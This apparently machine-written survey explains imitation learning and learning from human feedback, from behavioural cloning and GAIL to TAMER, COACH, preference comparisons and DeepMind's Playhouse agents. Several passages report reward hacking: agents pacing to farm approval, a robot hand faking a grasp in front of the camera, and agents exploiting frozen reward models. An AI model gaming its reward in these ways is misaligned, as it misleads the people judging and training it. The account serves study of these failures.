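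Steering a car or moving a robot's arm raises another problem, because a policy may not match continuous actions exactly. It can press the same key as the demonstrator, but it may output a steering angle of 0.31 when the demonstrator chose 0.30. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, meaning one that settles down by itself after a disturbance. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

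The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses two systems that produce recordings the learner cannot tell apart. The corrections that steady one system make errors grow in the other, so a learner that copies them may apply them in the wrong system. Doing nothing would be safe, but it would not copy the demonstrator. When they simulated a system of this kind, doing nothing and acting at random both ended with smaller errors than any trained policy.

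The proof applies to policies whose output varies smoothly with the situation and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. Action chunking can avoid the problem by having the policy choose several actions at once and carry them all out before the next observation. In a stable system, errors can shrink during that time. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, also reduced the problem in simulation, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can avoid it. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in every case.

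### Copying the wrong cause

A policy can also predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason, a mistake called causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always occur together, so a network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and because the light is off, the network doesn't brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians ahead, and drives better.

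More recordings of ordinary driving do not help much, because the light is on in those too. Holding back some recordings as a test does not reveal the problem either. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this by adding the player's previous action to the screen in games such as Pong. Policies that could see it predicted held-out recordings of Pong better than those that could not, but scored worse when they played. The researchers also reproduce results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which the only difference between two policies was whether they received the car's recent path:

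| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information looked better on the recordings, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Recordings alone aren't enough to find the real cause. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of its n inputs hidden. They then either let the network act with different subsets and see which earn the most reward, or ask the demonstrator about the situations where the network's choice of action varies most between subsets. DAgger helps for a similar reason, since its data would include moments when the agent is heading for a pedestrian with the light off and the demonstrator says to brake.

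The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it. In one, driving policies that see their own speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each form has so far needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another form. The paper describes DAgger as a general but expensive remedy.

### Matching the overall distribution of behaviour

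DAgger teaches recovery by asking the demonstrator for more answers. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, GAIL, in which the agent practises in the environment and the demonstrator does nothing further. Its target is the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy is in each state s and takes each action a there:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

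P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and the discount rate γ gives less weight to later visits. A policy that usually copies the right action but spends half its time stuck behind a chair has a very different occupancy measure from the demonstrator's.

To compare the two, GAIL trains a classifier that receives a state and an action and outputs c, the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not the agent. In the form that Burnwal and colleagues give, the agent's reward is

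r = log c − log(1 − c)

If the classifier gives a 90 per cent probability that a moment came from the demonstrator, the reward is 2.2. If it gives a 90 per cent probability that the moment came from the agent, the reward is −2.2. Reinforcement learning makes the agent's behaviour harder to tell apart from the demonstrator's. The classifier then learns to detect smaller differences, and the two training steps keep alternating. When the classifier can do no better than chance, c is 0.5 and the reward is 0 everywhere.

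Suppose every demonstrator walked down the middle of a corridor, but the agent has drifted to the wall. An agent trained by behavioural cloning has no example to follow there. GAIL gives low rewards near the wall, where the agent's behaviour looks unlike the demonstrations, and higher rewards in the middle, so the agent can learn to go back.

Ho and Ermon also show that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a perfect match would be a perfect copy. When the match is imperfect, GAIL and behavioural cloning tolerate different errors. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy to collect it. They proved that in its simplest form this procedure ends up matching the occupancy measure, so an algorithm can aim for the match directly. On simulated bodies with many joints, GAIL did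 much better than competing methods. Its main drawback is that the agent has to try things out many times in the environment, which is easier for a virtual character than for a car.

*AMP* (2021) adapts the idea to animated characters with simulated physics. A classifier trained on clips of recorded motion gives the character a "style" reward for moving as in the clips, and a separate reward covers the task, such as reaching a target. The clips don't need labels matching movements to tasks, because the character learns during training which clips to use and how to blend them. In the psychologists' terms, the character imitates how people move, but the result it achieves comes from the task reward rather than the demonstrations.

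### Learning from videos of games

The methods so far use recordings researchers made for the purpose. Far more video of people playing games exists online, but it usually shows only the screen, not the keys the player pressed.

OpenAI's Minecraft model VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022) dealt with this by training two networks. The first was an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), it learned from a fairly small set of recordings that included the players' actions, and then filled in the missing actions for a much larger collection of online video. The second network, the policy, learned by behavioural cloning from the resulting 70,000 hours of labelled video. The first network's task is easier because its input includes what happened after the action,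 whereas a policy has to choose an action before its effect is visible. For example, if the view swings to the right between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse to the right.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used gameplay videos that already showed the players' actions. In these videos, a gamepad displayed in a corner of the screen lights up as the player presses its buttons. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video, located the gamepad by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and trained a network to read it. The network was 96 per cent accurate for buttons and somewhat less reliable for joysticks. A policy trained on all the video too often pressed nothing, so the researchers kept only stretches in which the player was active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also masked the gamepad in the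 training images, because the policy could have learned to rely on it, as with the brake light.

NitroGen takes a single image as input and outputs the next 16 actions at once, a form of action chunking. Without further training, it completed a fair share of the 30 test tasks in ten commercial games. To measure how well its skills carry over to a new game, the researchers left one game out of the training data, then trained the model further on a limited number of recordings from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action game, the pretrained model's success rate was 52 per cent higher on combat tasks, 25 per cent higher on navigation and 5 per cent higher on tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52 per cent gain would raise a success rate of 40 per cent to about 61 per cent. The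 results show that skills common to many games carry over well, but they don't measure how well NitroGen plays a game when it has been trained on no recordings of it.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent that acts through mouse movements and key presses, the same controls a person uses for any program. The developers started with a model that already understood images and text, and trained it on over 20,000 hours of play along with other material. Some players thought aloud while playing, and the agent learned to write similar thoughts before acting at important moments.

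Much of the work on Game-TARS went into preventing the model from learning shortcuts. More than 90 per cent of the recorded actions were the same as the one before, so a policy that always repeated the previous action would look over 90 per cent accurate but never start a new one. The developers therefore gave the first moment of each action full weight in the loss and halved the weight with each repeat, so that holding a key down for 20 moments has slightly less total weight than two new actions. Small delays in the recording equipment had also paired some actions with images that already showed their effects, so the developers used the visible mouse pointer to realign them. The trained model also tended to press common keys such as W even when the instructions gave different controls, so the developers randomly swapped keys during training and stated the new controls in the text.

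Game-TARS had about twice the success rate of the best earlier agent on a set of Minecraft tasks, and in unfamiliar 3D web games it did nearly as well as people who were also new to them. In the same Minecraft comparison, VPT's average success rates were 6.0 per cent on tasks out in the world, 3.6 per cent on combat and 0.8 per cent on tasks that involve menus, such as crafting. Game-TARS's lead over VPT can't be credited to better copying alone, because Game-TARS also started with knowledge of language and images that VPT lacked.

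### What copying alone did not achieve

NitroGen's developers say that it cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead, and only reacts to what is on the screen. The recordings had no instructions attached, so the policy could not learn to connect requests with actions. Game-TARS and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 do follow instructions, but neither was trained on recordings of play alone.

Adding recordings helps an agent less in situations that differ more from the recorded ones. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 training runs in which more data improved performance in the worlds it came from. Training on a greater variety of worlds improved performance in related worlds but brought only limited gains in distant ones.

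The developers of an agent called Gamer tested it at different stages of training. After copying about 2,400 hours of play, it reached 34.4 per cent of the milestones in one side quest and 47.9 per cent in another, neither of which had been in its training data. After a further 1,000 hours of annotated play and then reinforcement learning, it reached 80.0 and 83.6 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the additional recordings, and both quests belonged to a game it had already trained on. But reinforcement learning also gave it feedback on whether its own attempts had worked, which recordings cannot provide.

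Recordings also have an advantage over trial and error, because they take the agent through long sequences of sensible actions that it would rarely find by chance. *Physical AI* reports tasks that policies trained on human demonstrations could solve but the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. However, the cloning loss penalises a harmless deviation from the recording as much as a disastrous one if the policy gave the recorded action the same probability in both cases. It also doesn't reward an agent for finding a better way than the demonstrator's. Someone who sees an agent put a cup just out of reach knows that it has done badly, but behavioural cloning can use that knowledge only if the person records another demonstration.

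## Learning from approval

In the simplest form of training on approval, the trainer presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the program turns each press into a number such as +1 or −1. How the program should use that number depends on what the trainer meant by the press.

Suppose a trainer wants an agent to walk down a corridor and go through the door at the end. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back. Anyone watching would understand what the trainer wants, but whether the agent ever goes through the door depends on how its designers chose to interpret the numbers.

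### What "good" could mean

One option is to treat approval as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible. Q-learning, the table method described earlier, would then update its estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here f is the trainer's feedback, α is a small step size, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state. The max Q(s′, a′) term gives a step credit for any approval it makes available later. Suppose the agent in the corridor is one step from the door, γ is 0.9, and the episode ends when it goes through. Going through earns 1. Stepping back, stepping forward and then going through earns −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21. Pacing back and forth forever earns 2.11, so an agent that maximises approval never leaves.

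Researchers call a loop like this a positive reward cycle, meaning that the agent returns to where it started with a net gain. The trainer could break it by rewarding only the final step, or by making the penalty for stepping back larger than 0.71. But the trainer would have to realise that the agent was adding up the numbers.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, start from a different assumption. They argue that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads, so the feedback is a verdict that includes the long-term effects. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict the feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction:

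w ← w + α(h − w·x)x

Here h is the trainer's feedback, x is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the predicted feedback. The rule has no term for the future. In the corridor, the predictions approach +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so the agent keeps stepping forward until it goes through the door.

People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, so a key press may be a response to any of several recent actions. TAMER divides the credit among them according to how likely each one is to have prompted the key press. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the program treated each key press as a response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The latest action therefore got no credit, the one before it got 25 per cent, and the two before that got 37.5 per cent each. The program makes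 no changes when the trainer doesn't press a key, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

TAMER learned quickly. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. One earlier method needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than any TAMER agent, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

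### Praise for improvement

A fixed verdict on each action is not quite what trainers give, though. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain forbidden squares. For two rounds, some dogs went straight across the forbidden squares, some took a long but permitted route, and some took the best route. In the third round every dog took the long route. The researchers compared the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats):

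| What the dog had done before | Mean feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden squares | 9.8 |
| Taken the long route | −18.3 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

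A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return we expect if the agent behaves as usual from state s. Suppose the three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the long route is worth 5. If the dog almost always takes the worst route, V is about 0, so the long route has an advantage of about +5. That advantage falls to about −5 if the dog almost always takes the best route, because V is then about 10.

The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. Under the formula, a dog that always takes the long route should get feedback of about zero for taking it again, but people punished it. Perhaps they were losing patience because the dog had ignored two rounds of correction.

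The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH, uses feedback to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + αf∇π(a | s)/π(a | s)

∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights θ to make the chosen action more likely. Positive feedback moves the weights in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. The agent gets more feedback on the actions it takes more often, and dividing by the action's current probability compensates for this. In the corridor, COACH makes steps forward more likely and steps back less likely, so this agent goes through the door too.

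COACH and TAMER respond differently when a trainer gives less praise for something the agent already does well. The researchers demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They first trained TAMER to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. To see why, suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 is 4 less than predicted, so with a step size of 0.6 the prediction for staying falls to 2.6, below the one for driving. Under COACH's rule, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

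COACH learned all five behaviours tried on the robot, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simplest. One of the two that TAMER failed to learn used luring, as with Dobie. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a reward of +4. COACH gives past actions credit for a reward, with less credit for older actions, much as susceptibility fades over time in a Norn's brain. The credit halved in about half a second for ordinary rewards but took nearly four minutes to halve for a +4, so the robot's actions all the way to the cylinder received credit. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which training strategies COACH could use.

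### Approval as a label on the right action

A fourth interpretation is that "good" means "that was the correct action" and "bad" means "that was not". The size of the number then carries little or no information, and the agent's job is to work out which policy the trainer has in mind. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method called Policy Shaping that does this with Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in:

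P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | policy) × P(policy)

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with even odds between forward and back, and assumes that the trainer presses the right key 90 per cent of the time. One "good" for a step forward makes the odds 9 to 1 that forward is correct, and a second makes them 81 to 1. If the trainer then presses "bad" by mistake, the odds return to 9 to 1, and the agent still goes forward. According to the survey, the experiments on Policy Shaping used a simulated trainer, so they did not show how well the method works with people.

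A trainer can also tell the agent the right action. *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) combined such advice with a programmed reward in an imitation of the game Minecraft. The agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 100 for finding an object. If a program simply adds the trainer's feedback to such a reward, silence is hard to interpret, because a zero looks good beside −1. Lin and colleagues kept the advice separate from the reward. Their program follows the advice while the agent's own estimates are poor, and relies on it less if it often conflicts with those estimates. With accurate advice, again from a simulated trainer, the agent learned a difficult maze faster than without it, but the advice didn't help in an easy one.

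### How people give feedback

Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which of these interpretations best fits real trainers in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), using a task much like the corridor. Participants had to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden, using feedback that ranged from a shock to treats. If people think of feedback as something a dog will try to collect, they should avoid creating positive reward cycles.

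In the first experiment, each participant judged 24 separate steps, and 36 of 39 people produced at least one cycle that, in their own opinion, a dog would enjoy repeating. The researchers could not assume that one treat makes up for one shock, so they also asked participants which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing, and used the answers in this count.

People might correct this once they saw a dog learning. In a second experiment, the dog improved over several days and then did the task perfectly for seven days in a row. People gradually gave it less praise for the steps along the way, but were still praising them at the end. By then, the total feedback for one six-step loop through the garden was no longer clearly above zero.

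The third experiment used six real learning programs. Two inferred the correct policy from the feedback, and four maximised it as reward. People taught the first two to go to the house. The other four learned to stay on the path, where they were praised, but often didn't enter the house. Participants did not respond by praising them less, and in one version they gave slightly more praise to the programs that were better at exploiting it. Simulated trainers that rewarded only reaching the house could teach all six programs, so the task was not too hard. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child and the feedback was praise or scolding.

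This is strong evidence against treating feedback as reward, at least for tasks with several steps. It is weaker evidence that "good" always labels the right action. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in the first experiment by their feedback, 15 people used it to label right actions, but another 16 praised the dog for being on the path whichever way it was walking. The continued praise in the second experiment is also hard to reconcile with COACH, since a dog that does the right thing every time has nothing left to improve. People seem to mix several meanings in their feedback, though almost none of them used it as reward. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, a later work, provides similar evidence, because its experiments found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

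### Learning from comparisons

All these methods also need a person to watch the agent as it learns. That is practical for two minutes with a robot, but an agent may need thousands of hours to learn an Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks, but tested it on what *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* calls simplistic toy problems.

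*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train an agent from human comparisons of its behaviour. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better or that they are equally good. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. The researchers found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, and that people had to look at less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

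To learn from a comparison, the program needs to connect the rewards it predicts with the choice a person makes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system in chess. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives one clip a total of 3 and the other a total of 2, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.73. With the same logarithmic loss as in behavioural cloning, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second. Either way, training raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the total for the other, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability.

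People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. To limit the damage from these mistakes, the program calculates the loss as if 10 per cent of answers were random. If the totals differ by 5 and the person picks the worse clip, this reduces the loss from 5.0 to 2.9.

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
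2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its new predictions go back to the first process.

The program trains several reward models and tends to choose pairs on which they disagree, since an answer about those pairs should be more informative. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

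The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. It took 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot trained on it also did a backflip, but much less elegantly. The same people made the comparisons, wrote the function and judged the elegance, so this is more a demonstration than a test.

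Other tasks had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons improved at most of the games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human judgements did better than one trained on the score with the same learning algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

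Comparisons leave open what a person means by "better". Using the Bradley–Terry formula means assuming that people add up what happens within a clip, and reinforcement learning then treats the result as reward. A model that learned +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back would cause pacing again, but a person can correct that by comparing a clip of pacing with one of standing still and rating them equal. Training then brings the clips' total rewards closer together. If the reward for standing still is 0, the penalty for a step back must come to equal the reward for a step forward, which is enough to make the agent go through the door.

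### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts out acting at random may give people nothing useful to compare. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dealt with this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by training the agent on recordings of an expert playing before asking for comparisons. The agent then kept learning from the recordings as well as from the reward model. In one version, the program also added its own comparisons, each marking a clip of the expert as better than a clip of the early agent.

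They tested this on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. A program that looked up the game's score made most of the comparisons, which let the researchers run many experiments. The table gives average scores for the expert and for two kinds of agent, both of which learned from the expert's recordings:

| Game | Expert | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on the game's score |
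|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

In Pong, the expert lost on average, but the agent won easily, which it could not have done by copying alone. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The recordings mattered most in games where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons without recordings made no progress. Recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, but in Enduro they hurt the agent's performance because the expert was not very good.

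The agent still did far worse than the expert in most of the other games. One reason is that a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, the player uses a submarine to shoot enemies or to rescue divers and bring them to the surface. The comparisons did not show how much more a rescue was worth, and the agent never learned to surface.

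When people made the comparisons instead of the program, the results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human answers were mistakes. Tests with deliberately added errors suggested that mistakes at this rate matter little in most games but do considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

The other cause was that people rewarded something slightly different from the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball go to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent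 repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The researchers had told people to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but people encouraged progress anyway, much as the dog trainers did.

### Approval without the task

An agent can also win approval by looking as if it has done the task. In one experiment OpenAI describes, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the judge to be holding the object. The reward model may have been working perfectly, since people did approve of what they saw. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

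In other cases the agent finds behaviour that people would reject but the reward model scores highly. Ibarz and colleagues produced this deliberately by taking reward models from successful training runs, no longer updating them, and using each one to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. As training went on, the predicted reward rose steeply while the actual score collapsed.

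A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips it was trained on, just as a cloned policy is reliable only in situations like the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour the model scores highest, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Timing is one source of these mistakes. If people prefer clips in which the agent picks up a key, the model may give some of the credit to the moments just before the agent touches it, because the formula uses only the total for each clip. An agent could then collect reward by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away.

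The remedy, which resembles DAgger, is for people to keep comparing clips while the agent learns. They then see any exploit once it becomes common and can mark it as bad. When Christiano and colleagues had earlier collected comparisons only at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally endlessly. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, exploits persisted only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the score recovered.

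That result is encouraging, but it comes mostly from a judge that could read the score, so no camera angle could have fooled it. People who compare clips of a hand that only seems to grasp will keep approving of it, however often the program asks them, unless they get a better view.

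## Combining demonstrations and approval in one agent

Developers who use both demonstrations and approval usually start with demonstrations because, as in the Atari experiments, an agent that acts at random gives people little to judge. DeepMind researchers gave the same reason in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021), a paper about MIA, an agent that learned to carry out household requests by copying people. If an agent moving at random brought somebody a cup once in a million two-minute attempts, people would have to watch for almost four years, on average, to see it happen. An agent that has copied people first succeeds often enough to get both praise and criticism, and the researchers expected people to be more willing to keep interacting with it.

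The arithmetic of GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, shows the same problem. The program makes several attempts at one task and gives each attempt an advantage, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, define as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the program learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

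1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is 0.8 per cent if p is 0.001, and 99 per cent if p is 0.5. Trial and error can still work from a random start if each attempt takes little enough time and computation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but it could play millions of games, and the rules determined who had won.

MIA learned only by copying people, from about 276,000 five-minute recordings, and it fell well short of them. It succeeded at over 70 per cent of the requests people made, which was 75 per cent of the human rate. Predicting recordings better also didn't always mean doing what people wanted better. People rated MIA lower when the researchers stopped training at the point where it best predicted held-out recordings than when they kept training. But MIA was a good base for further learning. With about an hour of new recordings, it learned to clear a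 table or shelf, which it couldn't do before.

### The Playhouse agents

DeepMind added approval the following year, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Playhouse is a virtual house with several rooms, whose layout and contents change from one episode to the next. One player, the setter, makes requests or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. The training went as follows:

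1. Behavioural cloning trained an agent on recordings of people playing both roles.
2. People then played the setter, with this agent as the solver. In some episodes a second person watched, took over the controls when the agent was failing, and handed them back afterwards.
3. Raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regression.
4. A reward model learned from the marks.
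5. A new agent started with the cloned agent's weights and learned to collect reward from this model. It also kept training on the human recordings.

The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Their instructions used the example of a request to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. The solver should get a positive mark for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark for picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over. It should also get a positive mark for asking a sensible question, such as which of two balls the setter means.

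Christiano and colleagues had asked people to compare two clips of the same robot or game. That is harder in the Playhouse, where two episodes can differ in rooms, requests and conversations. A rater might have to decide whether carrying the right duck to the wrong shelf is better than miscounting the chairs. To avoid such judgments, the researchers compared two moments of the same episode. If a rater marks progress between an earlier moment and a later one, that counts as a preference for the later one.

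### Turning marks into rewards

The researchers call their method *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry* modelling. The reward model outputs a number U(t), the utility, based on everything the solver has seen and read up to time t. For two moments t₁ and t₂, with t₂ the later, the loss depends on the marks between them:

only positive marks: −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

only negative marks: −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))

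no marks: C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula written in terms of a difference, and C is a constant. The program skips pairs that have both kinds of mark between them. Suppose U rises from 0.5 to 2.5 as the solver picks up the duck. If the rater marked this as progress, the loss is 0.13. If the rater marked it as a mistake, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the later utility down and the earlier one up. The third line keeps U steady while nothing worth marking happens.

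The program also made its own bad examples by replacing an instruction or a reply in about a third of the episodes with one from a different episode, so that the solver's behaviour no longer matched the conversation.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over a whole episode, nearly everything cancels:

[U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(T) − U(T − 1)] = U(T) − U(0)

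The corridor agent described earlier could keep gaining reward by pacing back and forth, because it earned 1 for a step forward and lost only 0.5 for a step back. Here, if a step forward raises U from 2 to 3 and a step back returns it to 2, the agent earns 1 and then loses 1, so its total depends only on where it finishes, however many times it paces.

With a discount rate γ below 1, the cancellation is no longer exact, because the loss comes slightly later than the gain and so counts for less. The agents trained with γ = 0.96. Pacing forever between U = 2 and U = 3 is then worth

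1 − 0.96 + 0.96² − 0.96³ + … = 1/1.96 = 0.51

Stepping forward once and staying there is worth 1, so pacing is still worse. This holds for any loop. If we collect the terms for each moment, the discounted return is a weighted average of the later utilities, minus U(0). An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the agent does best by reaching a high utility quickly and keeping it.

The argument depends on U returning to its old value when the agent returns to its old position. But U depends on the whole history of the episode, so a faulty reward model could raise it a little with each lap, and pacing would again increase the agent's total reward.

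The researchers also tried a simpler design. A model predicted where raters would place their marks, and the agent received +1 or −1 for each predicted mark. This agent performed better than the cloned one but significantly worse than agents rewarded for changes in U. One possible reason is that the predicted marks don't necessarily cancel out when an agent undoes its own work.

### Practice without people

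An agent needs far more practice than people can take part in. The researchers therefore recreated the start of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's half of it, step by step, while the agent acted freely as the solver. But the replayed setter cannot respond to the agent, so a question such as "the white or the red one?" goes unanswered.

They also trained an agent to play the setter by copying human setters. Solvers that practised with this artificial setter did about as well with live people as solvers that practised with recordings, but worse on a set of difficult requests.

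### What approval added

People judged that the new agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time in live five-minute sessions. The paper gives this as 93 per cent of the human rate in some places and 92 per cent in others, which implies that people in the solver's role succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The agent trained by cloning alone did significantly worse.

More copying would not have closed the gap between the cloned agent and the combined one. On a programmed test of requests to put one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates to its weights. An agent that switched to the combined training at that point ended with about twice the success rate. Making the cloned agent larger did not make up for the lack of approval either. When people judged 162 difficult scenarios, the combined agent, with 71 million weights, did better than a cloned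 agent with 165 million, and was faster. Approval helped more with moving and handling objects than with answering questions.

The agents described earlier, which learned from programmed rewards and did badly when people judged them, had the same two-stage training. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation is therefore not enough. But those agents had practised only six kinds of templated request, while the agents trained on human judgement practised requests that people had made. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from human judgement and how much from more varied practice.

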